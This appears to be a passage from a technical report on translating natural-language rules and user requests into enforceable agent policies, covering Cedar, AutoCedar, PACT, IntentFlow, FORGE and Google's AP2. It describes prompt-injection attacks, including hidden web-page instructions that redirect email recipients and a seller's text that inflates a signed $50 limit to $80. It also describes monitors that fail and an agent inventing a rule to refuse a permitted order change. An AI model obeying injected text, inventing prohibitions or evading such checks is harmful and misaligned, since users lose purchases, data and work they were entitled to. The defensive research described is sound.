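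In one mismatch, the textbook statement was that a nonempty set of square matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. The agent's Lean version looks like a word-for-word translation, but it is false. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but does not contain the identity. Gemini and one of the three human reviewers each gave the translation 10 out of 10. In another mismatch, a condition about every loop in a region did not refer to the loop, so it was always true.

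Compiler feedback nearly tripled the number of good translations, but it also made a successful compile weaker evidence of a good one, because the agent could keep changing a statement until the errors stopped. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them (83 percent). With the compiler's error messages as its only tool, it produced 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127 (63 percent). When the agent had compiler feedback, the judges accepted 82.9 percent of translations from runs of one or two steps and only 11.5 percent from runs of 19 to 24, though harder statements presumably also take longer.

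Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced statements that compiled about 95 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83 percent of all the statements from each model. It rejected 25 translations by one model and 29 by the other, but two stronger models reviewed these and found only four real translation errors. Most of the other rejections came from the judge's mistakes or from defects in the textbook statements. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, current models clearly mistranslate this kind of text far less often.

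That progress creates a problem for the checker. Let *e* be the share of compiled translations that are wrong, *f* the share of correct ones that the judge rejects, and *m* the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}$$

Suppose *f* and *m* are both 10 percent. If 30 percent of the translations are wrong, 79 percent of the rejected translations are actually wrong. If only 1 percent are wrong, that figure drops to 8 percent, and a reviewer has to dismiss about eleven false alarms for every real error. The same arithmetic applies to a model that checks whether Datalog rules are faithful to a handbook. As translators improve, the checker has to improve too, or its warnings become hard to use.

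The fact that a policy compiles is therefore only weak evidence that it matches its author's intent, especially after a model has revised it to fix compiler errors. Better models help only with the difficulties that translating a handbook shares with translating a theorem. Mathematical skill doesn't help a translator determine, for example, whether the shop counts platinum customers as gold.

### From English to Cedar

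Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that translates English rules into Cedar, an open-source language it developed for specifying who may do what. The service, announced in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), enforces the rules at a gateway between agents and their tools. Cedar blocks any action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it.

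AWS's guide to the service, *Writing policies in natural language*, advises authors to specify who may act, which tool they may use and under what conditions. It advises against phrases such as "when the amount is reasonable" and against "A or B and C" without brackets. The shop's sentence is incomplete by that standard because it doesn't say who processes refunds. The advice is sensible, but it makes the author responsible for noticing what is vague, which is part of the translator's job.

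AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how software checks policies. The software first derives a schema, a list of the valid tools and parameters, from the tools' descriptions, and rejects any policy that refers to something else. It then turns each policy into a mathematical formula and looks for policies that allow everything, block everything or contain impossible conditions. In one example, a policy permits a refund only if the customer's tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum", where the policy's writer meant "or". When an administrator attaches policies to a gateway, the software analyses them together, so it would detect, for instance, that a ban on refunds under $500 for gold customers cancels a permission for refunds under $100. A setting determines whether such a finding stops the new policy, according to AWS's *Policy create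 and update*.

These checks are useful, and people are bad at doing them by eye. But they should miss the five refund faults in Cedar too, because each faulty policy allows some refunds, blocks others and contradicts nothing. AWS reports that the checks significantly improve the accuracy of the translations but gives no figure.

Another AWS tool compares a policy with its earlier version. In the company's example, an administrator adds a condition to an exception about limited-edition products. An order for 73 of these products, which the old policy blocked, now gets a bulk discount. The tool reports the new policy as "more permissive", although the change looks like a tightening. If the shop already had a correct refund policy, the same comparison would expose a revision that let trainees approve refunds. The tool can't check a first translation this way because there is no earlier version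 to compare it with.

AWS's examples also show how easily a condition can be attached to the wrong person. They read the customer's tier from the logged-in user's access token, which the model can't alter, and this prevents the agent from inventing a customer's gold status. But if the user is asking about a gift they received, the token gives their own tier, so the policy relies on trustworthy data about the wrong person.

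Some researchers add a check on meaning. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which also translates into Cedar, pairs a "hard critic", a program that looks for syntax errors and contradictions, with a "soft critic" that judges whether the policy reflects the original text. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) go further by settling the meaning before producing the policy. Their system numbers every sentence of the requirements, and a model translates each condition into a small piece of Cedar. A reviewer, either a person or another model, compares a plain-English version of each piece with its source sentence and approves or rejects it. The system requests clarification if the text doesn't make clear whether a list of permitted cases is complete.

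AutoCedar calculates floors and ceilings from the approved pieces. A floor is a set of requests that the final policy must allow, and a ceiling is the most that it may allow. In the paper's example, a musician shares an album with her band, her producer and her fans. One floor allows band members to download any track that isn't under embargo, and the ceiling allows such downloads only to the band and the producer. A model then writes the policy, and a solver compares it with the floors and ceilings over every possible request. If the policy fails, the solver produces a request for which the policy gives the wrong result, and the model tries again but can't change the floors or ceilings.

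This comes close to the agreement standard, because the exhaustive comparison is now between two pieces of Cedar. The reviewer works with English only when comparing one sentence with one condition, which is easier than assessing a whole policy, but mistakes there go undetected. Suppose the schema records "band member" as a role that a user either has or lacks. The condition then looks correct, but it lets a member of any band download the album. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can detect this error, so the reviewer has to catch it when approving the schema.

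AutoCedar's policy made exactly the same decisions as an independently written correct policy in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. In a second test, the researchers derived 316 access requests from requirements documents in healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar's schema could express 270 of these, and its policy decided 268 of them correctly, so 46 of its 48 failures were requests the schema could not express. With direct generation, the schema could express 253 and the policy decided 109 correctly.

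Reviewed tests can also help check whether the logic matches what the written rules mean. According to a short notice, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, a related Amazon service diagnoses failing tests and proposes changes to the logic, and the user approves each change. For the shop, one test for a refund of exactly $100 and another for a gift would be more useful than any amount of syntax checking.

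### Rules about order and whole procedures

The refund rule is simple compared with what people write for coding agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FAVA*, collected the instruction files (CLAUDE.md or AGENT.md) that developers keep for their agents in public software projects. In 90 percent of the projects, the files contained rules about order, such as not committing code before running the tests. More than 40 percent had nested conditions, such as allowing internet access only for queries to an official source.

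A limit such as "less than $500" can be checked using only the details of the current call. A rule about order also requires a record of what happened earlier, and it is easier to mistranslate. "Run the tests before committing" presumably means after the last edit, but a policy that requires only an earlier test run would accept one from last week. When Palumbo and colleagues applied FORGE to a coding agent, their policy blocked the agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every recent edit.

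FAVA describes a system of the same name that uses a model to extract permissions from text and a solver to check actions against them. The formal guarantee does not cover the extraction. The system made the right decision in 90.5 percent of 801 test cases, but on two of the four test sets it blocked 69 of the 72 tasks it should have allowed. On one of those two sets it scored 84.4 percent, the same as a keyword filter that blocked every task. FAVA is designed to refuse whenever the model rates a task as risky or unclear, so it would be of little use to a shop that wants to pay refunds.

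Whole procedures are even harder to translate, because a translator can lose steps as well as conditions. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira et al., 2026) describes a compiler for skills, which are written procedures that an agent can load. One skill, on American health-privacy law, requires the agent to check that an outside company has signed a privacy agreement before sending it patient data. The compiled program always runs that check first, but a model still decides whether a text contains patient data.

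The researchers compiled 11 compliance skills with three models and had GPT-5 compare the results with expert-reviewed lists of requirements. By its count, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost none of the mandatory requirements, and GPT-5.6-Sol lost 2.5 percent. But the three compilers built only 84, 81 and 72 percent of the requirements into the program's structure and left the rest as instructions for a model to follow. Even the built-in share includes steps where the program guarantees only that it will call a model, not what the model will answer.

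Compilation was still a large improvement. Agents that worked from the written skills met 26 to 54 percent of the requirements on average, compared with 96 to 100 percent with the compiled programs. However, the count of lost requirements doesn't include any that the compiler added, so a compiler that made up extra requirements would score just as well.

### Prohibitions that nobody wrote

Models do invent requirements. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searches for styles of customer behaviour that make agents fail at tasks they could have completed. One type of failure it reports is "spurious constraint inference", in which the agent wrongly concludes that the rules forbid a request and refuses it.

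In the paper's example, a simulated customer of an online shop wants to change the delivery address on a laptop order and swap the laptop for another model. The shop's rules limit how often a customer can modify the items in an order. The agent, running on GPT-5.4, misread this as allowing only one change of any kind to an order, and asked the customer to choose. She chose the address change and didn't get the other laptop. In a comparison run with the same rules and tools, a customer who made both requests together at the start got both changes.

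The researchers don't estimate how common this is, and one conversation doesn't show that the order of the requests caused the mistake. But an enforcement point can't repair this kind of failure. It checks the actions that an agent proposes, and here the agent never proposed the second change, even though a perfect policy would have allowed it.

If a translator made the same mistake while writing the policy, the invented rule would apply to every customer, however they phrased their requests, and even an agent that understood the handbook would be bound by it. A customer told that the shop allows only one change per order would have little reason to doubt it. Somebody at the shop could find the invented rule by checking which handbook sentence each rule came from, if the translator had recorded this.

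## Recording the source of each field: IntentFlow and related systems

Aviation has kept records of this kind for decades. DO-178C, the standard that regulators in the United States and Europe accept for approving aircraft software, requires developers to trace each software requirement to a higher-level one. It calls a requirement "derived" if it has no such parent or specifies behaviour beyond what the parent does. Suppose a display is required to show the airspeed, and a programmer decides that it will hold the last reading for half a second if the sensor stops responding. The original requirement didn't cover that case, so the programmer had to choose what the display would do. DO-178C permits such decisions, but developers have to identify them as derived, explain why they exist and pass them to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system, because a choice that looks harmless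 in the code could mislead a pilot.

An agent's inferred and default fields are derived requirements in this sense. The aviation rule allows guesses, and marking them is useful mainly because each one then goes to somebody who can judge it. For the paper order, that person is the office manager. She has a few seconds rather than a certification programme, so the marks have to be accurate enough for her to skip every unmarked field.

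Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes a similar mark for agents. It is a single-author internet draft, which anyone may post with the Internet Engineering Task Force, so it is far from being a standard. It covers software that has only a natural-language prompt and must derive from it a declaration of what the session should achieve. The declaration then includes the entry "derived: true", the prompt itself, the name of the model or procedure that derived it, a confidence score from 0 to 1, and any warnings about ambiguity. If the software constrains the target to something other than what the prompt implied, the principal must acknowledge the change before the session starts. Sato is as strict about narrowing as about widening, and calls silently reducing the scope "a governance failure".

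The draft's flag covers the whole declaration, though. For the paper order, it would apply to both the $200 cap, which the manager stated, and the Oak Street address, which a model guessed. She would learn that a machine had interpreted her sentence, but not which parts of the interpretation to check.

### A record for one field

It is more useful to keep a separate record for each field. The table shows the record for the supplier field when the vendor list marks one usual supplier of paper and when it marks two.

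| Entry | One usual supplier on the list | Two usual suppliers on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Vendor 0417, Hartley Office Supply | Vendor 0417, Hartley Office Supply |
| Kind of source | Resolved | Inferred |
| Quoted words | "our usual supplier" | "our usual supplier" |
| Record consulted | Approved-vendor list, one match | Approved-vendor list, two matches |
| Translator | Lookup program, with its version | Language model, with its name and version |
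| Widening or narrowing | Neither | Both, if the manager meant the other supplier |
| Confirmed by | Nobody (not required) | Nobody yet |

The value and the quoted words are identical in both columns, so a record of only those two items would hide the model's choice. The number of matches reveals it, and a program can count matches without any information about paper.

The widening entry is the hardest to fill in because it compares the field with what the manager meant. Software can make a cruder comparison, between having the field and leaving it out. For example, a limit of one order allows less than no limit. The supplier field has no such baseline, so an accurate entry for it has to be conditional.

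If the manager later approves Hartley, the software should fill in the last row and keep the label "inferred". Changing it to "stated" would erase the record that she accepted a suggestion, which matters if the order goes wrong and somebody has to work out why.

Some formats have no field for recording where a limit came from. In AP2, Google's protocol for agent payments, an amount limit in the *payment mandate* has a type, a minimum, a maximum and a currency, but no source for them.

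### Checking the record in code

A model could fill in the whole record itself, but a model that guesses an address can just as easily write "stated" beside it. The label comes out of the same process as the guess, so it proves nothing until a program that the model can't influence has found the words. The program can make four checks, in this order:

1. The quotation exists. The program searches for the exact words in the principal's own message, stored where the model can't edit it. It doesn't search the whole conversation, because that also contains web pages and emails the agent has read. If the translator quotes "deliver to Oak Street" and the manager never wrote that, the address is not a stated field.
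2. The value follows from the quotation. For the cap, a parser turns "under $200" into an amount below 200.00 and compares it with the policy. For the supplier, the program looks up the quoted phrase and requires exactly one match.
3. The source may set this field. A supplier's web page can provide the price of a box of paper, but it can't raise the manager's cap. A company rule can set the expiry date.
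4. Anything unknown fails closed. If a check doesn't return a clear yes, the field grants no authority, and the software refuses the action or asks the manager.

Payment software can make the second check very precise. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) describes a design for cryptocurrency wallets in which the principal sees a merchant, an amount and an expiry. The wallet uses registries it trusts to convert the merchant into payout addresses, the currency into a specific token on a specific blockchain, and the amount into the token's smallest units, and the agent cannot influence the result.

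*Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) lets a validator, a program that checks an agent's work, block that work only if the validator can observe its inputs inside the trusted boundary, its criterion is deterministic and linked to a source, and the same state always produces the same output. A second model's judgment that a quotation "seems to support" a value would not meet these conditions, though it might still be a good reason to ask the manager.

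A request isn't authorised just because it passes the checks for form. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026), which deals with agents in financial markets, describes a deterministic compiler that turns requests into structured candidates and rejects any it can't compile. A candidate only makes explicit what authority someone is requesting. A candidate for a live trade may still need fresh prices, risk controls and the user's authorisation before it runs.

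*A Sentence Is Not a Wallet* describes MandateFence, a similar commercial system from FluxA, which sells wallets for agents. MandateFence compiles a payment instruction into a mandate. The software standardizes amounts, dates and merchant names, and a model extracts candidate fields. A program fits these into a fixed schema, and deterministic validators reject any field that is missing, unbounded or unsupported. The main requirement, which FluxA calls source faithfulness, is that evidence for each field must come from a source allowed to grant that authority. A rejection includes a reason, such as a missing limit on the amount, so the agent can ask the user about it.

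FluxA reports weak results for this design. On a benchmark of 370 cases, MandateFence made the right decision 73.2 percent of the time, while rejecting everything would have scored 71.4 percent. MandateFence never rejected an instruction it should have approved, but it approved 37.5 percent of those it should have rejected. That works out to about 99 wrong approvals out of 264, which is a lot for a system meant to fail closed. FluxA says that the tested version lacked some of the evidence it needs, and that the best mainstream model had higher overall accuracy. The benchmark scores only the decision to approve or reject, so a mandate with the wrong budget or recipient would count as correct if approval was the right answer.

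### Which sources may set which arguments

The third check needs a way to decide which sources can set which fields. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called PACT that does this for each argument of a tool call, meaning each value the agent passes to a tool, such as the recipient or body of an email.

Fan and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise a web page and email the summary to the boss. The page has to influence the body of the email but must not influence the recipient. A monitor that gives one verdict on the whole call can't make this distinction. If it blocks calls that depend on the page, the boss gets no summary, but if it allows them, an instruction hidden in the page can change the recipient. They prove that any monitor of this type must make one mistake or the other in some settings.

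PACT gives every argument one of six roles. Targets include recipients, web addresses and file destinations. Commands and credentials are what they sound like, content is the text being sent, selectors pick out an object, and control arguments change how a tool behaves. Every value has a label listing its sources and its level of trust, in the order trusted constant, user, tool output, external content. A target or command needs a more trusted source than content does. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their labels:

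$$\text{sources}(v)=\text{sources}(v_1)\cup\text{sources}(v_2)$$

$$\text{trust}(v)=\min\bigl(\text{trust}(v_1),\,\text{trust}(v_2)\bigr)$$

If the agent copies an address from a web page into a notes file and later reads it back, the address is therefore still recorded as coming from that page. Without this tracking across steps, security in a controlled test fell from 100 to 80 percent.

A value can become trusted only if a trusted procedure issues a certificate for it. For instance, a company directory could certify the address it returns for "my manager". The certificate applies only to specified roles, and the value's label still lists its original sources. A confirmation in the supplier's record should work the same way, adding the approval to the history without replacing it.

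PACT made no mistakes in 17 test scenarios when it was given the correct roles and source labels. In deployment, software has to infer both. PACT uses fixed rules for clear cases, such as an argument named "recipient", and a model for sources that the rules leave ambiguous. On 20 real tools, it got 87.1 percent of the roles and 77.4 percent of the sources right.

An accuracy of 77.4 percent is low for a policy with several fields. If each of the six fields in the paper order independently had that chance of a correct label, all six would be right only about 21 percent of the time. Errors are unlikely to be independent, however. PACT also assigns the less trusted label when it is unsure, so many of its errors probably block legitimate work rather than let an attack through. But Fan and colleagues report that the most important remaining failure is PACT assigning too much trust to a tool's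 output.

They also ran PACT on AgentDojo, a benchmark that mixes ordinary office, banking and travel tasks with hidden malicious instructions. On the three strongest of five models, PACT stopped every attack, and the agents completed 38 to 46 percent of the ordinary tasks. CaMeL, an earlier defence that keeps untrusted tool output away from the model doing the planning, also stopped every attack, but the agents completed only 29 to 31 percent of the tasks. Without a defence, they completed 46 to 60 percent.

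Palumbo and colleagues found a bigger gain from checking arguments separately when they tested their enforcement point, FORGE, on the same benchmark with GPT-4o. With no policy, the agent completed 83.7 percent of ordinary tasks, but 14.1 percent of attacks succeeded. Task completion fell to 33.2 percent under a policy that treats consequential actions as untrusted once untrusted text has entered the agent's context, but only to 62.5 percent under one that checks where individual arguments came from. Fewer than 1 percent of attacks succeeded under either policy.

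### IntentFlow: a trusted source with the wrong value

A trusted source can still supply the wrong value. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. No attacker is involved and the directory is reliable, so a check on sources alone accepts the address. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) calls such a value trusted but unauthorised. The paper's system, IntentFlow, checks the value's source and also compares the value with the user's request.

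IntentFlow first turns the request into an intent contract, which lists the action and the expected recipients, file paths, participants, dates and so on. A small model, GPT-4o mini, extracts the contract, and ordinary code then parses the dates, standardizes database queries and drops any field the chosen tool doesn't have. An alias directory with 15 entries and 77 aliases turns phrases such as "my manager" into addresses. A second registry does the same for the servers the agent may query, and detects web addresses that use lookalike letters. People maintain both by hand.

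When the agent proposes a tool call, IntentFlow traces each argument and labels it as coming from the user's intent, an internal document, a document with injected instructions, a mixture, or an unknown source. A list of recipients gets the label of its least trusted member, so an attacker can't hide an extra address among legitimate ones. IntentFlow requires arguments that determine whom or what the call reaches to match the contract or appear in the request, but content such as an email body can come from documents.

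IntentFlow gives each argument one of four verdicts: allow, sanitise, confirm or block. It applies the strictest verdict to the whole call. It computes a fingerprint of an approved call and checks it again just before the tool runs, so nothing can change the arguments in between.

The table compares the blocking version of IntentFlow with two simpler checks. The first results column covers a general set of attacks, and the other two cover a test set built around trusted but unauthorised values.

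| Check | General attacks executed (of 200) | Trusted but unauthorised values executed (of 50) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the value only | 101 | 50 | 50 |
| Value must appear word for word in the request | 74 | 0 | 34 |
| IntentFlow | 24 | 0 | 50 |

The word-for-word check, a simplified imitation of CaMeL, stopped all 50 wrong values but also rejected 16 legitimate tasks because the user had named a person or server by an alias. IntentFlow completed those tasks by looking up the aliases, which shows why a system needs resolved fields. The 24 attacks that IntentFlow missed all changed content, such as the subject of an email to a legitimate recipient. None of the 134 attacks on recipients, paths and similar arguments succeeded against it.

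IntentFlow can also ask the user to confirm unresolved cases instead of blocking them. In a separate test with 30 legitimate requests that depended on identifying a server, the blocking version completed 14 and the confirming version completed 28. Neither executed any of the 30 attacks. A version that let unresolved cases through completed no more legitimate requests than the blocking version and executed 5 attacks.

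When they measured the gain from confirmation, Ameur and colleagues assumed that the user always answers correctly. They didn't test real users. The confirming version sent the user 40 of the 50 trusted but unauthorised values, and the researchers counted all 40 as blocked. A user who approved every prompt would have let all 40 through.

The researchers' main results also assume a correct contract. The benchmark supplied the contracts, the roles of the arguments, and labels showing which documents contained injected instructions. When the researchers had the model extract the contracts for 400 tasks, no decision changed, but they conclude only that these tasks were too easy to test extraction. Inferring the roles was harder. On 150 arguments from other software, their method missed 25.9 percent of those that carry authority, and a missed argument skips the strict check.

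IntentFlow labels the arguments of each call carefully, but the contract that Ameur and colleagues describe doesn't separate the fields a user stated from those the extraction model inferred. Once the model has written a recipient into the contract, IntentFlow treats that recipient as the user's intent. If the model had misread "my manager" and put the legal team's address in the contract, IntentFlow would have enforced the wrong address.

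### Recomputing the agent's choice

A contract can't always name the right value in advance. If a user asks an agent to delete the largest file in a folder, nobody knows which file that is until the agent has listed the folder. Source labels don't help, since every file name in the listing has the same source. For such requests, Palumbo and colleagues have FORGE work out the answer itself and compare it with the agent's. In simplified form, their Datalog rules are:

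```
TargetOK(a) :- Target(a, v), Request(q),
               Criterion(q, f, order), Listing(t),
               v = pick(t, f, order).

Deny(a)     :- Target(a, v), Request(q),
               Criterion(q, f, order), Listing(t),
               s = pick(t, f, order), s != v.
```

`Criterion` takes the sort property and direction from the user's request, here file size and largest first. `pick` applies them to a listing and returns the top file. The first rule authorises a deletion only if the agent's target *v* is that file.

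The first rule accepts a target if any listing in the agent's context selects it. Under that rule alone, an agent could delete the largest file, list the folder again, delete the new largest file, and keep going. An attacker could also arrange for a search to return a single file, which would then count as the largest. The second rule guards against both by blocking the deletion if any listing selects something else. As written, it would presumably also block a legitimate deletion if a larger file appeared between two listings, but wrongly blocking a deletion is safer than wrongly allowing one.

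This check covers only the criteria someone has programmed. In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted the highest-rated hotel under a certain price, and the attacker instructed the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for the same dates. FORGE's rule didn't check price or rating, and the hotel was in a trusted catalogue, so three such bookings went through in 4,745 attacked runs.

The criterion also has to come from the principal. A program could easily confirm that Hartley has had more orders than the other supplier, but the manager never said to choose by past orders.

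### When a real quotation doesn't cover the limit

A quotation can be genuine and still fail to support the field it is attached to. IntentFlow has a simple version of this problem because, before looking at any documents, it labels any value that appears in the request as user-provided, even if the value is only a fragment of a longer string. If the request contains manager@company.com, the nonexistent address ager@company.com also counts as user-provided. If the user names a file as the source of some text, IntentFlow also accepts that file as the place to write the result, which could overwrite the original. The same rule would let the agent email press@company.com even if the user wrote "send it to my manager, not to press@company.com".

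Better parsing could fix these cases, but not the paper purchase, where the translator applied the $200 cap to each order separately and the agent spent $736. "Under $200" is in the manager's message, the number 200 follows from it, and she is entitled to set the cap. All four checks pass, but she didn't specify whether the cap covers one order or everything the agent spends.

Palumbo and colleagues encountered this problem when they had a model translate an airline's customer-service rules. Their pipeline numbers the requirements in the text and labels each Datalog rule with the requirement it came from, so part of the coverage and faithfulness checks becomes a simple lookup. In another step, a model describes each rule in English without seeing the original text, so that it can't read the intended meaning into the rule. The pipeline then compares this description with the original. It also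 revises the policy until it matches a model's judgments of recorded decisions.

The researchers produced five translations this way and tested each on 15 customer-service runs. Eight of the 75 runs failed, seven of them on the same cancellation task. The main cause was an overly broad rule. The airline requires customers who cancel on the basis of travel insurance to have a reason that the insurance covers, but the translation required such a reason for every cancellation, including those allowed on other grounds.

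A requirement number could not reveal this error, because the airline does have a rule about covered reasons. The comparison with recorded decisions did not reveal it either. The recordings contained only three attempted cancellations, and the judge labeled all three as violations, so a rule banning all cancellations would have matched those labels equally well. The translator and the judge were also the same model, so a shared misreading would not have shown up.

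DO-178C's definition handles this better than a simple search for a source. A requirement that goes beyond its parent is derived even though it has a parent, so the airline's cancellation rule would need its own justification. For an agent's policy, the translator could treat scope as a separate field. The $200 amount would be marked as stated and "per order" as inferred, with no quotation to support it. The manager would then have one specific thing to confirm. This works only for the kinds of scope that the policy's designers thought to list, such as the period, the number of orders and whether delivery counts.

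### How firmly the person said it

A provenance label shows who supplied a value but not how strongly that person meant it, so a correct quotation can also leave out the speaker's doubts. If the manager writes "probably keep it under $200, I'm not sure what paper costs now", the cap comes from her words, but she might well accept $210.

*Notes2Skills* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws instructions for agents from laboratory notebooks. Scientists write observations, doubts and plans side by side, and an agent that later processes their data has to treat them differently. The system therefore labels each passage that should affect later work as a fact, a judgment or a suggestion. "I am not sure the second read is reliable" is a judgment. If an agent discards the reading because of that sentence, it turns a doubt into a decision, which Liu and colleagues call uncertainty laundering. The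 opposite failure is to treat a firm instruction, such as one to cut off an invalid part of a recording, as an opinion.

The labels describe how the author expressed something, not whether it is true. They are also separate from a model's confidence in its own extraction, which the score in Sato's draft measures. For example, a model could be 99 percent confident that it was correct to label the manager as unsure.

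Notes2Skills splits the work between a model and a deterministic program, an approach that would also suit policies. The model finds and labels the relevant passages, and the program compiles them into instructions for an agent, keeping each label and the original excerpt. Strong actions, such as excluding a file, need explicit authorisation and supporting evidence in the data. If the evidence later supports acting on a tentative note, the software can act, but the note keeps its "judgment" label. In an audit of 149 labelled passages, the program preserved every label and excerpt.

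The researchers then had an agent decide what to do with 48 recordings from three laboratory sessions, such as keeping a file, shortening it or sending it for review. With passages and labels that people had checked, the system made the right decision on 15 of 17 files in the first session, all 22 in the second and 7 of 9 in the third. With passages and labels supplied by a model, it was right on 14, 15 and 2 files respectively. The model had found most of the real instructions, but in the second and third sessions more than half of the passages it extracted were not instructions, and the compiler could not distinguish them from real ones.

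## Payment limits the agent drafts and the user signs: Google's AP2

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025. Under AP2, a shopping agent drafts the limits on its own spending, and the user signs the draft to approve it as a mandate. Shops and payment companies then check each purchase against the mandate. The current version, 0.2, came out in April 2026 and added purchases that the agent completes while the user is away. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys, will continue standardising the protocol.

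### From the draft to the receipt

AP2's *Agent Authorization* sets out the steps:

1. The agent writes the content of the mandate.
2. A trusted surface shows this content to the user.
3. The user approves it, for instance with a fingerprint, and the agent receives a signed mandate to store.
4. Later, a verifier such as a shop asks the agent to prove its authority, and the agent presents the mandate.
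5. The verifier checks the purchase against the mandate and returns a signed receipt.

A trusted surface is a screen that all the parties rely on to get the user's informed consent, such as a wallet app or a fixed part of the shopping app. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* allows a language model to handle communication for the shop, the wallet or the payment processor, but not for the trusted surface. It also requires ordinary code to do all the checking. Google's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that an agent reads), so they treat every model as a potential attacker.

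A closed mandate authorises one transaction, with a specific cart, shop and amount. If the user is present, they see the finished cart and approve the closed mandate themselves. An open mandate contains constraints that a later purchase must meet. One of Google's examples is "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". The user approves the open mandate and leaves. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it writes a closed mandate, signs it with its own key and presents both mandates to the verifier, which checks the closed mandate against the constraints in the open one.

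Each purchase needs two mandates. The shop uses the checkout mandate to check what the agent may buy, and the payment companies use the payment mandate to check what it may pay. A digital fingerprint of the cart links the two mandates, so a thief can't use the approval for one cart to pay for another.

### One open mandate, field by field

The example of an open payment mandate in AP2 belongs to an order for a pair of limited-edition trainers.

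| Field | Value in the example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Type | `mandate.payment.open.1` | The verifier must match this exact type and version |
| Amount range | US dollars, minimum 0, maximum 20000 | The payment can be at most $200, because the amounts are in cents |
| Allowed payees | Demo Merchant | The money must go to a shop on this list |
| Reference | A fingerprint of the open checkout mandate | The purchase must fall under that checkout mandate, which lists one pair of shoes |
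| Agent's key | A public key | Only the agent with the matching private key can use the mandate |
| Creation and expiry | Two times, one hour apart | The mandate lapses after an hour |

The office manager's paper order only partly fits this format. "Under $200" becomes a maximum of 19999 cents, assuming the range includes its end points. Hartley goes on the list of payees, and there is a field for the expiry. A checkout mandate can also list acceptable products by identifier, each with an exact quantity. To use that constraint, the agent has to choose the brands and the number of boxes before the manager signs, and she mentioned neither. AP2 has no standard constraint for the delivery address, so the guess about Oak Street would presumably first appear in the shop's checkout, after she had left.

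AP2 mostly builds in the limit of one order. For repeated purchases, a mandate can include a recurrence constraint and a budget that caps the total. Otherwise, the agent must not present the mandate again unless it has received a receipt showing that the previous attempt was rejected. This would stop the agent that ordered paper four times because a confirmation page failed to load, since a failed page is not a rejection. But the agent's own software has to follow this rule. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to, so protection against a misbehaving agent depends partly on the agent's developer.

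The units could also cause mistakes. The specification defines the amount range in whole cents, but the short example beside the definition has a maximum of 100.50. The budget constraint has no stated unit, and its example, 1000.00, looks like dollars. If an agent wrote a budget in cents and the verifier read it in dollars, the limit would be 100 times too high.

AP2 requires a verifier to treat any constraint it doesn't recognise as failed. Suppose the agent's developer adds a delivery-address constraint, which AP2 permits, but Hartley's software doesn't support it. Hartley has to refuse the order, and can return an error that brings the manager back to approve the finished cart. This rule is safe, but it protects only limits that are in the mandate. Constraints are optional, so if the agent leaves out the list of payees, the payment mandate doesn't itself restrict who gets the money.

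### What the signature establishes

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved this text and that nobody has changed it since. The key may belong to the user, who has a digital credential from an issuer that the verifier trusts. Or it may belong to the company that provides the agent, which signs after its own trusted surface has obtained the user's consent. The mandate for the trainers uses a company key, named `agent-provider-key-1`. With a company key, the verifier has to trust that the company asked the user and kept the key away from the agent.

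The signature doesn't show which values the user asked for and which the agent supplied. AP2 defines eight constraints for payment mandates and two for checkout mandates. As of late August 2026, the documentation lists no property for any of the ten that records where its value came from. The standard fields don't include the user's original request either. The closest thing to a source record is the description of the amount in a closed payment mandate, "Final value confirmed by the user". But when the agent shops alone, it signs the closed mandate itself, and the user has confirmed only a range. A developer could add source labels, since AP2 allows extensions, but other companies would have no reason to make their software read them.

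This fits poorly with one of AP2's stated principles, "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", which Google presents as its answer to agents that misinterpret a request. A mandate does give verifiers a firm basis for refusing purchases beyond what the user signed. But the agent writes the mandate after working out what the user wants, and the AP2 specification doesn't cover that step. For purchases made in the user's absence, the agent must first tell the user what it thinks it should buy, and the user must confirm. The user therefore has to catch any wrong guess by reading the draft. If the manager signs a mandate for twelve boxes of paper, the record looks the same whether she asked for twelve or the agent chose the number and she didn't object.

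### A $50 request and an $80 limit

A user's approval is weak evidence of intent when someone else has influenced the draft. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rates eight as high risk. In one demonstration, the user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The seller's text influences the agent's draft, and the user signs an open mandate with a maximum of $80 and no restriction on who gets paid. The seller then charges $80 for the same camera. The purchase passes AP2's checks because it is within the signed limit.

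The trusted surface showed the $80 and described the extra $30 as headroom for the checkout. The user accepted that, and nobody forged a signature.

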